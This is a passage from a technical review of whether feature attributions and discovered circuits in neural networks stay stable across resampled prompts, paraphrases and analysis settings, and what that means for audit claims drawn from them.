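samples. For ε = δ = 0.05, that is 738. If the label survives every test, 59 samples are enough to conclude, with the same confidence, that no more than 5% of the possible additions would change it. This doesn't rule out a rare addition that would.

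The method works on any model. An earlier certificate in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) can guarantee that adding up to a certain number of patches never changes the label, but it requires a smoothed model that averages predictions over randomly masked inputs. If each patch stays visible with probability λ, the guarantee covers at most 1/(2λ) added patches. Covering two requires hiding three quarters of the patches on average, which reduces accuracy. The certificate also applies to the smoothed model, so it would not support a claim about the original model.

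These two certificates show that the selected patches are enough for the prediction, which is closer to faithfulness than to stability as defined here. Neither guarantees that the method would select the same patches in a near-duplicate image.

### Whether the method or the model is fragile

A changed explanation is not a fault if the model reached the same answer in a different way. Ju and colleagues demonstrated this with a model built so that the words it uses can be identified. Its first part selects about 20% of the words in a film review, and its second part predicts from those words alone whether the review is positive. They searched for synonyms that would change the selection as much as possible without changing the prediction.

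With 10% of the words replaced, the average F1 overlap between the words the model used before and after was 0.32. For 31.8% of the reviews, the search found a version in which the model used none of the same words. With 20% replaced, the overlap fell to 0.18 and the share with no words in common rose to 50.5%. Because the model used different words in these cases, a faithful explanation would have had to change too.

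The experiment shows that a model's reasons can change without its answer changing, but the synonyms were a worst case, so ordinary paraphrases may have much less effect. An unchanged label is weak evidence of unchanged reasoning, because with two possible labels, even a random change of reasoning would leave the answer the same about half the time. Requiring nearly equal probabilities is stricter but still not conclusive, since Bensmail found two networks that gave one case almost the same probability for different reasons. Ju and colleagues suggest testing attribution methods on models trained to resist such attacks and leaving out predictions with low confidence.

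Running a second attribution method on the same inputs can help show whether variation comes from the method or the model. For ViT-B/32, XGrad-CAM's maps for consecutive frames had a correlation of 0.07, while Grad-CAM's had 0.97. The model and frames were the same, so the variation is more likely to come from XGrad-CAM than from the model, although a second method can also miss a real change.

A more direct test is to remove the words that each explanation ranks highest from both versions of the text. If the model relies on "dull" in one version and "slow" in the other, removing each word should affect the output only in the version where the explanation ranks it highest. If both words matter equally in both versions, the attribution method caused the change in ranking. The result can depend on how the analyst removes words, so a conclusion is safer if it holds under several kinds of removal.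 Ju and colleagues made each of three attribution methods come out best in turn by switching between deleting words, replacing them with likely alternatives, and replacing them with blanks.

Researchers with access to the model's internals can check whether the change occurs there. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong, 2026) reports that some layers represent the shared meaning of paraphrases in stable directions, separately from differences in wording, and that altering the stable part affects the output. If those directions barely change between two paraphrases but the attributions change noticeably, the attribution method is the most likely cause.

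*PSF-Med* (2026) describes a scan-reading medical model that gave different answers to formal and casual versions of the same question, such as whether an image showed "cardiomegaly" or "a big heart". One internal signal measured 280–386 for formal wording and below 50 for casual wording. Changes in the signal correlated with shifts in the model's decision (0.71), and removing the signal undid a substantial part of the effect. An explanation that stayed the same for both wordings would have hidden this weakness from an auditor.

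## Circuits found from new samples, reworded prompts and other settings

A circuit is supposed to explain how a model handles a class of prompts, so a new batch of prompts from that class should yield much the same circuit. How closely the circuits match depends on how the search scores edges and chooses which to keep.

### How a circuit search works

Most automated searches start with pairs of prompts. In the name-completion task that Wang and colleagues studied, a clean prompt might be "Then, Lisa and Sara went to the garden. Lisa gave a drink to", and the next word should be "Sara". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "Lisa" with a third name, so either "Lisa" or "Sara" could come next. The analyst also chooses a metric, such as how much higher the model scores "Sara" than "Lisa".

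To measure an edge's importance exactly, the analyst patches it, which means running the model on the clean prompt but replacing the signal on that edge with the signal from the corrupted prompt. If the metric falls sharply, the edge matters. Each pair of prompts requires one patched run per edge, or 32,491 runs for GPT-2 small.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all these effects at once. As *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains, it needs only two forward passes through the model and one backward pass, however many edges there are. If an edge carries the activation a and the metric is M, its score is

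(a_corrupted − a_clean) × ∂M/∂a

with the gradient taken on the clean prompt. The formula assumes that M changes in a straight line, which can be badly wrong. Suppose M equals a until a reaches 1 and then stays at 1, and that a is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching the edge lowers M by 1, but the slope at a = 3 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), EAP scores had only a weak correlation with the exact effects (R² = 0.27).

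A refinement called EAP-IG (IG stands for "integrated gradients") moves from the corrupted input to the clean one in small steps and averages the gradient along the way. In the example, the gradient is 1 for a third of the way and 0 for the rest. The average is 1/3, so the score is −3 × 1/3 = −1, which is correct.

The analyst then averages each edge's scores over all the prompt pairs and keeps the edges whose averages have the largest absolute values. Méloux and colleagues start with 30 edges and add more, up to 2,000, until some of them form a path from the model's input to its output. Pruning edges that lead nowhere can leave a circuit with fewer than 30 edges.

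Choosing the top edges can turn small changes in scores into a very different circuit. Suppose a search keeps three of five edges:

| | Edge A | Edge B | Edge C | Edge D | Edge E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, first batch | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Average score, second batch | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 |

No score changes by more than 0.02, but the circuit goes from A, B and C to A, D and E, so the Jaccard index between the two circuits is 0.2.

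How often this happens depends on how much each edge's score varies between prompts. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues found that the standard deviation of EAP scores was often larger than the mean, while for exact effects it was about half the mean. If two edges have independent scores with true averages of 0.30 and 0.28, a batch of 100 prompts puts them in the wrong order about one time in six when the standard deviation is half the mean, and nearly one time in three when it equals the mean.

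*Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that circuits in image models became steadily more stable as the number of samples grew. Edges starting at attention heads were the least stable.

### New samples and paraphrases

Méloux and colleagues tested EAP-IG on three tasks: completing names, choosing a verb that agrees with a noun ("The worker" or "The workers"), and continuing sentences such as "The plan lasted from the year 1142 to the year 11" with a later year. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters, one tuned to follow instructions.

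The researchers changed the prompts by bootstrap resampling, by generating entirely new datasets, and by paraphrasing the existing prompts. Bootstrap resampling draws prompts at random from the original dataset and allows repeats, so some prompts appear several times and others not at all. The researchers recommend at least 100 resamples. The table shows the mean Jaccard index between circuits.

| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
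|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Names, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Names, Llama (instruction-tuned) | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Years, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Years, Llama (instruction-tuned) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Verbs, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Verbs, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
| Verbs, Llama (instruction-tuned) | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |
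| Average | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

The averages do not all cover the same tasks. For the five rows that include paraphrases, the bootstrap average is only 0.43 and the average for new datasets is 0.75. The perfect scores for GPT-2 small also mean little, because its verb circuit had a single edge under nearly every setting, and a one-edge path from input to output has to bypass every attention head and layer.

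Bootstrap samples surprisingly gave less stable circuits than new datasets. The bootstrap is meant to imitate drawing new samples, so the two should give roughly similar results. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts. But the prompts may have differed between the tests, since the name task used both a published dataset and a separate generator. For Llama, the name-task circuits from bootstrap samples disagreed with the full model's prediction on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for those from new datasets. Such a large gap is hard to explain by resampling alone, so these results are weak evidence that resampling disturbs a circuit more than rewording does.

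A fairly stable circuit can still be a poor explanation. Llama's verb circuits had an average overlap of 0.80 across new datasets, the minimum that Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest for calling a circuit stable. But these circuits disagreed with the full model on 77% of prompts.

Circuits were generally less stable in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits in five larger models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, as the models graded texts. They used a version of EAP that also tracks word positions. When they paraphrased the instructions, the new circuits overlapped with the originals about as much as circuits from two halves of the same data overlapped with each other. Renaming the labels of the prompt's fields was the only change that noticeably reduced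 the overlap.

In the larger models, the top edges varied between halves of the data, but the heads and layers were mostly the same. A claim that certain components take part in grading may therefore hold on new data even when a claim about the connections between them does not.

### Changing the settings

Méloux and colleagues also kept the prompts fixed and changed the settings of the search. They tried seven combinations of scoring method, way of combining scores across prompts, and replacement for the patched signal, then compared each circuit with the most typical of the seven. For the instruction-tuned Llama, three of these comparisons gave a Jaccard index below 0.1:

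| Task | Setting | Edges in this circuit | Edges in the typical circuit | Edges shared | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Gradients from the clean and corrupted prompts only | 9 | 6 | 1 | 0.071 |
| Years | Median score instead of sum, and corrupted signal instead of average | 10 | 28 | 3 | 0.086 |
| Years | Steps between activations instead of inputs, and corrupted signal instead of average | 17 | 28 | 4 | 0.098 |

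Part of the disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. Even if all 10 edges in the second row were in the typical circuit, the index would be only 0.36. In an extreme case, for the Llama model without instruction tuning, one setting gave a 448-edge circuit for names, while the typical circuit had seven edges. The index was 0.016, which is 7/448, so the large circuit must contain all seven edges of the small one.

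*Circuit Condensation* (2026) found a milder version of this in name-task circuits from runs with different seeds. The median Jaccard index was 0.53, but the larger circuit contained a median of 93% of the smaller one's edges.

Méloux and colleagues produced 330 circuits for the year task in GPT-2 small to see what stays the same when many things change at once. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges ever appeared, so the circuits were all confined to a small part of the model, but they overlapped much less within that part. The most common edge was in 92% of the circuits, the tenth most common was in 62%, and only 94 edges were in at least 30%.

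Some settings change what the search measures, so circuits found under different settings would still differ with more data. One way to corrupt a prompt is to add random noise to the numbers that represent its words. The strength of the noise determines whether the search finds edges that respond to small disturbances or to large ones. In GPT-2 small, the overlap between circuits varied most at a noise level of about 0.2, in a range from 0.01 to 5. An audit claim based on a circuit should therefore state how the analyst corrupted the prompts.

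### Different sentence patterns, different circuits

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 verb-agreement prompts. The prompts used different templates, which are sentence patterns with blanks for the nouns and verbs. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups had almost no edges in common.

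This seems to conflict with the average overlap of 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrases, but the experiments differ in several ways:

| | Méloux and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts behind each circuit | A whole dataset | One prompt |
| Change in wording | Paraphrases | Different templates |
| Verb-agreement prompts | "The" and a noun, with no paraphrases | 15 sentence patterns |
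| Scoring method | EAP-IG | Conductance |

Averaging over a dataset can hide differences between prompts. Suppose half the prompts in every dataset rely on one set of 100 edges and the other half on a completely different 100. Each dataset gives the same 200-edge circuit, so the overlap between datasets is 1. But the overlap between two prompts from different halves is 0. The dataset's circuit is stable, but it doesn't describe how the model handles any one prompt.

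The grammar of the templates may explain some of the difference. In "The teachers the parent", the noun that determines the verb comes last. In "The senators like to watch television shows and", it is the second word, so the model has to carry information about it across the rest of the sentence. A person would call both tasks verb agreement, but the model could plausibly use different parts for them. Wu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

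They did test whether a circuit found from one of these two sentences works on the other. The two circuits had 712 and 754 edges and a Jaccard index of 0.126, about 11 times the level expected by chance. On the sentence about teachers, the full model gave the correct verb forms 12 percentage points more probability than the wrong ones. That sentence's own circuit gave the correct forms 7 points more, but the other sentence's circuit gave the wrong forms 22 points more. Someone who used the other sentence's circuit to control the model's choice of verb could therefore push the model toward the wrong form.

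Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find one circuit that covers a whole task, because people can phrase a task in countless ways. Their evidence supports caution about untested templates, but the overlap between circuits from different templates isn't always close to zero. In small models trained on computer code, it averaged 0.21–0.45 for circuits with about 5% of the edges, compared with about 0.03 by chance. Paraphrasing instructions also had little effect in the larger models that Feldhus and colleagues studied.

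Wu and colleagues also checked whether models whose weights are mostly zero use the same circuit for all templates. The overlap between circuits for different templates rose as the share of nonzero weights fell. But in one comparison, the overlap between circuits for unrelated tasks rose about as much, so the sparser models may have been using the same few parts for everything.

### Scoring edges by conductance

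For prompts that share a template, Wu and colleagues reduce the variation between samples with a better scoring rule. Suppose the input moves from corrupted to clean in K steps. Let gₖ be the gradient of the metric with respect to an edge's activation at step k, and let aₖ be the activation itself. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the activation:

(a_K − a₀) × (g₀ + g₁ + … + g_{K−1}) / K

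This gives every gradient the same weight, even if the activation barely moves during some steps and moves a lot during others. Conductance instead multiplies each gradient by the change in the activation during that step:

g₀(a₁ − a₀) + g₁(a₂ − a₁) + … + g_{K−1}(a_K − a_{K−1})

Wu and colleagues give an example in which EAP-IG's rule puts two edges in the wrong order. The input moves in three stages:

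| | Change in activation | Gradient | True effect | EAP-IG rule | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge 1 | 1/3, 1, 1/3 | 1, 0, 1 | 2/3 | 10/9 | 2/3 |
| Edge 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The activation on edge 1 changes most during the second stage, when it has no effect on the output. The EAP-IG rule does not account for this and ranks edge 1 above edge 2, although patching edge 2 would change the output more.

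Wu and colleagues prove that conductance always gives the right order when the output is a sum of separate branches, because each score then equals the exact change in its branch. Later layers in a real language model combine the branches in more complicated ways, so the theorem is a reason to prefer conductance but does not guarantee the right order.

They compared the two rules, conductance and EAP-IG, on four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. For each template, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and measured how much the resulting circuits overlapped. Circuits found with conductance overlapped about as much as those found with EAP-IG, or more. They were not consistently more faithful, so the gain was mainly in stability. Conductance also does not help with rewording, since Wu and colleagues used it to find the nearly separate circuits for different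 templates.

A circuit's faithfulness can also vary greatly between prompts largely because of how it is measured. The usual measure divides the circuit's response by the full model's, where a response is how much the metric changes between the corrupted and clean prompts. If the full model's response is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, the circuit scores 21 instead of a perfect 1, even though the two responses differ by only 0.2. For one prompt, the score of a 31-edge circuit was 0.267 away from 1, while that of a larger circuit was about 80 away. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend adding up the responses over all prompts before dividing, so that prompts with tiny responses don't dominate.

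### Grouping prompts before the search

If prompts within one task rely on different parts of the model, an analyst could sort them into groups and find a circuit for each. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) propose this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, after showing how easily a search can merge different mechanisms. They mixed addition problems with prompts about which object is in which box, and searched for a single circuit in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The table shows faithfulness, where 1 means a circuit fully matches the model and 0 means it does no better than an empty circuit.

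| Circuit found from | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Of the mixed circuit's edges, 15% appeared in the addition circuit but not the box circuit, 55% in the box circuit but not the addition circuit, and 28% in both. Faithfulness alone would have suggested a single mechanism for both tasks, so high faithfulness can't establish that a model uses only one mechanism on a dataset.

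Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote variants of four tasks, such as a name task with three people instead of two, and checked whether the circuit from one variant worked on another. Of 136 pairs of variants across three models, the circuits transferred in both directions for 43, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. In one model, the circuit found from questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

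Edge overlap poorly predicted which circuits would transfer. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that did not transfer. An auditor checking whether a circuit covers a new wording would do better to run the circuit on that wording than to compare edges.

Rai and colleagues score every edge on each prompt separately and note which edges account for 99% of the total. A clustering algorithm then groups prompts with similar edges. Clustering separated different tasks perfectly. It also mostly separated the variants in the seven pairs with no transfer, and in four of those pairs the resulting circuits clearly covered different variants. Random grouping produced a similar separation in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping.

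Within tasks, the researchers also told the algorithm how many variants to look for, which an auditor usually wouldn't know. The groups can therefore suggest where a task might involve several mechanisms, but each suggestion needs a separate test. One such test is to run each group's circuit on the other groups' prompts, with random groups for comparison.

### What Certified Circuits guarantee

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, give a mathematical guarantee about changes to the dataset. Their method works with any circuit search:

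1. Delete each example from the dataset at random with probability p, and run the search on the examples that remain.
2. Repeat this many times (1,000 in their experiments) and count how often each component appears in the circuit. A component can be an edge or a unit such as an image channel.
3. Certify a component as in the circuit if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs, or as out if it is missing from more than τ. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves the component out of the final circuit.

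The guarantee covers up to r edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example:

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, the formula gives 0.598/0.105 = 5.7, so the guarantee covers five edits.

The formula follows from a short argument. After r edits, the chance that the random deletions remove every edited example is pʳ. In those runs, the search sees the same data as before. The edits can therefore change a component's share of the votes by at most 1 − pʳ. A component that started with at least τ keeps a majority as long as

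τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ 0.5

Solving for r gives the formula. With five edits and 90% deletion, a 95% share could fall 41 points to 54%, still a majority. With six edits, it could fall to 48%.

The paper's main theorem states that a certified component stays certified after the edits, but this argument proves only that the component keeps its majority. A component at 54% would miss the 95% mark in a new run, so the method would abstain and drop it. Components that narrowly missed the mark before could also enter the circuit. An auditor who changes five prompts and repeats the whole procedure may therefore get a different certified circuit without contradicting the proof.

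Guarantees that cover more edits require deleting more data. The image experiments used 50 pictures per class, so deleting 90% would leave about five per run. Anani and colleagues mostly deleted 60% instead, which covers one edit. For language tasks, they covered up to 59 edits by deleting 99% of 100 prompts. That leaves one prompt per run on average, and about 37% of runs would have none. Before relying on a guarantee this large, an auditor should find out how the search handled the empty samples.

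#### Accuracy and size

Certified circuits were smaller than ordinary ones and usually at least as accurate. The table shows each method's results at the circuit size where it was most accurate, for an image network (ResNet-101) and GPT-2 small. ImageNet-A is a set of photographs chosen to fool image classifiers.

| Test | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, certified | Share of components, ordinary | Share of components, certified |
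|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 83% | 95% | 70% | 34% |
| ImageNet-A | 60% | 94% | 40% | 34% |
| Names, GPT-2 small | 100% | 100% | 30% | 13% |
| Years, GPT-2 small | 100% | 100% | 4% | 1% |
| Harder name task, unfamiliar wording | 85% | 91% | 30% | 30% |

The paper's headline gain of "up to 56%" is a relative increase, from 60% to 94% on ImageNet-A. On an image transformer, accuracy changed by only about two percentage points.

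The ordinary circuits in the table came from a single search, so part of the gain could have come from combining 1,000 searches. To check this, Anani and colleagues also built circuits from the components that appeared in more than half the runs. Those circuits were more accurate than ordinary ones but less accurate than certified ones, so the stricter threshold helped too. The 1,000 runs took only about 2.4 times as long as one ordinary search because the method scored each image once and reused the scores.

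Higher accuracy doesn't mean that a certified image circuit is a more faithful explanation. The researchers tested the crocodile circuit only on pictures of crocodiles, so a circuit that labeled every image "crocodile" would score 100%. On ImageNet-A, the full network was right only 7% of the time, compared with 94% for the certified circuits. A circuit that correctly labels images the network gets wrong is not reproducing what the network does. It may have isolated parts that respond to crocodiles, but it can't explain why the full network misses most of them.

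#### What the certificate leaves out

Anani and colleagues repeated the certification 40 times on the same images with different seeds for the random deletions. The circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.973, which shows that 1,000 runs are enough to make the votes repeatable. Another search method or another way of switching components off could still give a different circuit, because the certificate holds those settings fixed. The results from Llama show how much those settings can matter.

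The certificate's limit on edits also rules out most changes of wording. Moving 100 prompts to a new template changes all 100, more than the 59 edits that the largest certificate covers. The certificate also doesn't show that the circuit is correct, since a search that always returned the same edges would win every vote.

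## Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms and different audit claims

Repeating a circuit search with new prompts or settings often returns a circuit with different edges. The strongest defence of circuits is that these differences are harmless, because a model contains many subgraphs that do the same job and each search returns one of them. If so, two auditors with different circuits could both be right about how the model works. Their audit claims could still contradict each other if they concern the parts where the circuits differ.

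### Several circuits for one behaviour

One behaviour can have more than one correct circuit. Suppose a network reads x, which is 0 or 1, copies it to two units, and answers "yes" if the units add up to at least 0.5. If an analyst keeps the path through either unit and sets the other unit to zero, the network still answers correctly for both inputs. The two circuits share no edges, and an analyst cannot use more data to choose between them because there are no other inputs. With ten copies instead of two, keeping any one or more of them works, so there are 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 correct circuits.

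Trained networks can have this property too. Makou and colleagues describe an exhaustive search of small networks trained on logic functions. The search found several error-free circuits, several valid interpretations of each circuit, and several algorithms that fitted the same network. The number of valid explanations grew sharply with network size.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar case in GPT-2. They searched for a circuit that could complete names with every other edge set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both ranked the right name higher on every test prompt. They shared only 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 0.041, while two random circuits of the same sizes would share about 46. Low edge overlap therefore doesn't show that two circuits differ in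 how well they do a task.

The researchers also found a circuit with just three edges. They could exclude any one of the three and still find another good circuit.

Chen and colleagues consider each circuit one of many valid versions of the mechanism. It is less clear whether the intact model relies on all of them. When they removed only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance for a choice between two names, even though the remaining edges included 93% of the second circuit. A search that can switch more than 32,000 edges on or off may find combinations that solve the task on their own but contribute little when the whole model is running.

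### Testing circuits for common and rare words

Makou and colleagues tested whether differences between circuits reflect differences in what the model computes. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and the first five words again. The model had to predict the target.

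The researchers used words from four frequency bands and a fifth set that mixed the bands, with three samples of each. Their search method, ACDC, tries removing each edge in turn and keeps those whose removal would change the model's output too much.

In the four larger models, circuits from different bands had an average Jaccard index of 0.37–0.56, slightly lower than for circuits from the same band. Some edges appeared only in the circuits for one band. An analyst who looked only at the edges might conclude that the model has a special mechanism for rare words.

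To test this, the researchers started with the edges found in all five conditions, added the edges specific to one band, and measured the gain in accuracy on every band. In the largest model, the extra edges raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and by 73 points on the others, so about 97% of the benefit carried over to words for which the search had not selected them. Across the five models, this figure ranged from 81% to 97%. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 1–3 points.

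A core of edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Requiring edges to appear in all five conditions was too strict, since the resulting smaller core recovered only 14% in the largest model.

Makou and colleagues also ran a test that did not depend on a circuit. They took the model's internal activations from a prompt in one band and inserted them while it processed a prompt from another. In models with at least 160 million parameters, the output followed the inserted activations at least 94% of the time. When both prompts came from the same band, the insertion barely changed the output.

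#### Could the tests detect a real difference?

Finding no difference is informative only if the tests could have found one. Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small models on a task with two rules. A cue at the start determined whether the model had to copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorized table. Six models learned both rules and passed a separate test showing that they used different components for each rule.

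In these six models, the average Jaccard index was 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The tests can therefore detect different mechanisms, at least in small models trained to have them.

The circuits for common and rare words were not completely interchangeable, though. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were 92% accurate on more common words, but circuits found with common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to size, since the rare-word circuits contain more edges. When they switched edges off by replacing signals with averages instead of signals from corrupted prompts, the share of the benefit that carried over in the largest model fell from 97% to 66%. The difference between bands was not statistically significant,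 but the lower share is weaker support for interchangeability.

A smaller study of verb agreement gave similar results, with 94–99% of the benefit carrying over between bands. Both studies changed only the frequency of the words and the sample of prompts, so they don't show that circuits found with different metrics or search methods are interchangeable.

#### Different edges, similar steering

Circuits with different edges can also have nearly the same effect when researchers use them to change a model's behaviour. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) built circuits from SAE features and averaged the features' directions at each layer into a steering vector. Adding these vectors to the model's activations reduced behaviours such as toxic text and sycophancy (here, agreeing with the user's stated opinion).

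Saadatinia and colleagues built the circuits twice, using different random samples of examples. The edges had a Jaccard index of 0.77 for toxicity and 0.58 for sycophancy, while the steering vectors had cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97. The effect on behaviour barely changed. They explain that averaging makes the vector insensitive to which edges are in the circuit.

But this only worked with suitable contrast examples, which show the model without the target behaviour. With ordinary web text as the contrast for sycophancy, the new circuit shared no edges with the original, the cosine fell to 0.35, and steering had no effect. Even with a fresh sample of contrast examples from the same domain, steering reduced sycophancy by only 0.014, down from 0.070. A steering vector can therefore still work after moderate changes in a circuit's edges, but someone has to test whether it does.

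### From circuits to audit claims

Mahale studied what happens when two competent analysts use the same model and software but make different reasonable choices. The study used GPT-2 small and the name-completion task, and varied seven choices: how edges were scored, how they were switched off, where the corrupted signal came from, the metric, the threshold for accepting a circuit, the prompt wording, and the seed that selected the prompts. Every option came from a published implementation.

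One of the seven scoring methods crashed in every run, which left 15,840 specifications. A fixed program then turned each circuit into an audit claim modelled on the technical documentation the EU AI Act requires. In the main version, the claim gave the circuit's main location (early, middle or late layers) and its size (few, a moderate number or many components).

Only 7,561 specifications led to a claim, because in the other 52.3% no circuit met the threshold. The discard rate was 0.3% for comprehensiveness, which measures how much the model's performance drops when the circuit is removed, but 78% for sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit works alone. As a result, comprehensiveness accounted for 52% of the remaining specifications instead of the planned 25%. The flip rate was calculated from this uneven mixture, and a different acceptance rule could have changed it.

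Two randomly chosen specifications led to different claims 73.2% of the time. The most common claim (41.1%) was that the behaviour was in the early layers and involved many components. The next most common (28.5%) was that the same behaviour in the same model was in the late layers and involved few components, which contradicts the first. Even the simplest version of the claim, with only two possible answers, flipped 39.5% of the time.

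Agreeing on any single choice in advance would have helped only partly:

| Choice held fixed | Flip rate | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2% | |
| Metric | 59.4% | 13.8 |
| Way of switching edges off | 70.1% | 3.0 |
| Method of scoring edges | 70.2% | 3.0 |
| Threshold | 70.7% | 2.5 |
| Source of the corrupted signal | 70.9% | 2.2 |
| Prompt wording | 72.3% | 0.8 |
| Seed | 73.1% | 0.1 |

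The metric mattered most and the seed hardly mattered. The reductions add up to only about 25 points, which suggests that much of the disagreement comes from combinations of choices. The seed result means that two analysts who use the same seed but choose everything else differently will disagree almost as often as if their seeds differed too. It doesn't mean that one sample of prompts is always enough.

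The study covers one model and one task. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat it on Pythia-160m but had not run the replication when the study appeared in August 2026.

### How circuit size affects the results

Circuit size affected the claims more than any of the seven choices. The accepted circuits had between 10 and 10,000 edges. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the flip rate fell from 73.2% to 27.5%. The rate was 27.1% when the claim also left out size and named only the early, middle or late layers.

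These averages hide a sharp divide:

| Edges in the circuit | Specifications | Flip rate | Flip rate for random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

About 45% of pairs of equal-size circuits with no more than 2,000 edges led to different claims, while no pairs of larger circuits did. The overall figure of 27% therefore depends heavily on how many very large circuits the grid happened to produce.

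The perfect agreement among the largest circuits is weak evidence about the model, because random circuits with at least 1,000 edges also always lead to the same claim. They touch all 156 of the model's heads and MLP blocks (the other main type of component). This also explains why random circuits had a lower flip rate (67.7%) than discovered ones in the overall comparison, which is misleading. With size held fixed, random circuits flipped 42.3% of the time and discovered circuits 27.5%, so the searches do find something more consistent than chance.

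Differences in size also explain much of the low overlap between circuits. Half of all pairs had a Jaccard index of 0.04 or less, but a 10-edge circuit inside a 10,000-edge circuit has an index of 0.001. Given the number of circuits of each size, about 47% of pairs could not have exceeded 0.04, whichever edges they contained. The low median is therefore poor evidence that the searches found unrelated parts of the model.

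An analyst can't solve this by standardizing only how edges are switched off. The combination of that choice and the source of the corrupted signal accounted for 79% of the variation in circuit size, measured on a logarithmic scale. The table of single choices shows the effect of fixing only one at a time, so fixing both might reduce the flip rate more than the table suggests.

### What a low kappa shows

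In reply to the defence of circuits, Mahale argues that they do not behave alike and so are not interchangeable. Kappa was only 0.015 overall. As circuits grew, average accuracy rose from 51% to 95% and agreement from 52% to 92%, but kappa never exceeded 0.047.

That conclusion is too strong if "interchangeable" means using the same mechanism. Suppose two circuits are each right on 95% of 1,000 prompts and their errors are unrelated. Both are right on about 902 prompts and both are wrong on two or three, so they agree on 90.5% of prompts. Yet kappa is exactly zero, only because their few errors rarely coincide.

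Two such circuits could use the same mechanism to find the right name but be missing different minor parts that pruning removed. If the missing parts cause unrelated errors, kappa will be zero even though the main mechanism is the same. Two different mechanisms could also have a high kappa if both fail on the same difficult prompts.

This happened with the circuits in the study by Makou and colleagues. In models with at least 160 million parameters, pairs of circuits agreed on 78–93% of examples, but kappa was near zero for pairs from the same frequency band and 0.15–0.27 for pairs from different bands. Yet these circuits passed the transfer tests. Makou and colleagues take the low kappa values to mean that errors vary between searches, whereas Mahale takes a similar result as evidence against interchangeability.

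Circuits from the same band had the lower kappa, which is odd. One possible reason is that each sample had its own test sequences. If the researchers compared errors on different sequences, the errors would be unrelated however similar the circuits were.

A low kappa between the smallest circuits doesn't show that the model has two mechanisms for the task. Mahale's smallest circuits were right about 51% of the time, close to guessing between the two names, and two circuits that can't do the task will make unrelated errors. A third of the accepted circuits had only ten edges. Many of these may have passed on the comprehensiveness metric, since removing ten important edges can break a model even if those edges can't do the task alone.

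Low kappa matters when an audit claim concerns particular errors. If two auditors used the 95%-accurate circuits to predict where the model fails, each would list 50 of 1,000 prompts, and only two or three prompts would appear on both lists. To find out whether the circuits use the same mechanism, the auditors would need tests like those of Makou and colleagues, such as adding the edges found in only one circuit to a shared core and checking whether those edges help on the other circuit's prompts.

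### Why the two studies differ

Makou and colleagues changed different things than Mahale did and accepted very different circuits, so their studies contradict each other less than they seem to.

| | Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
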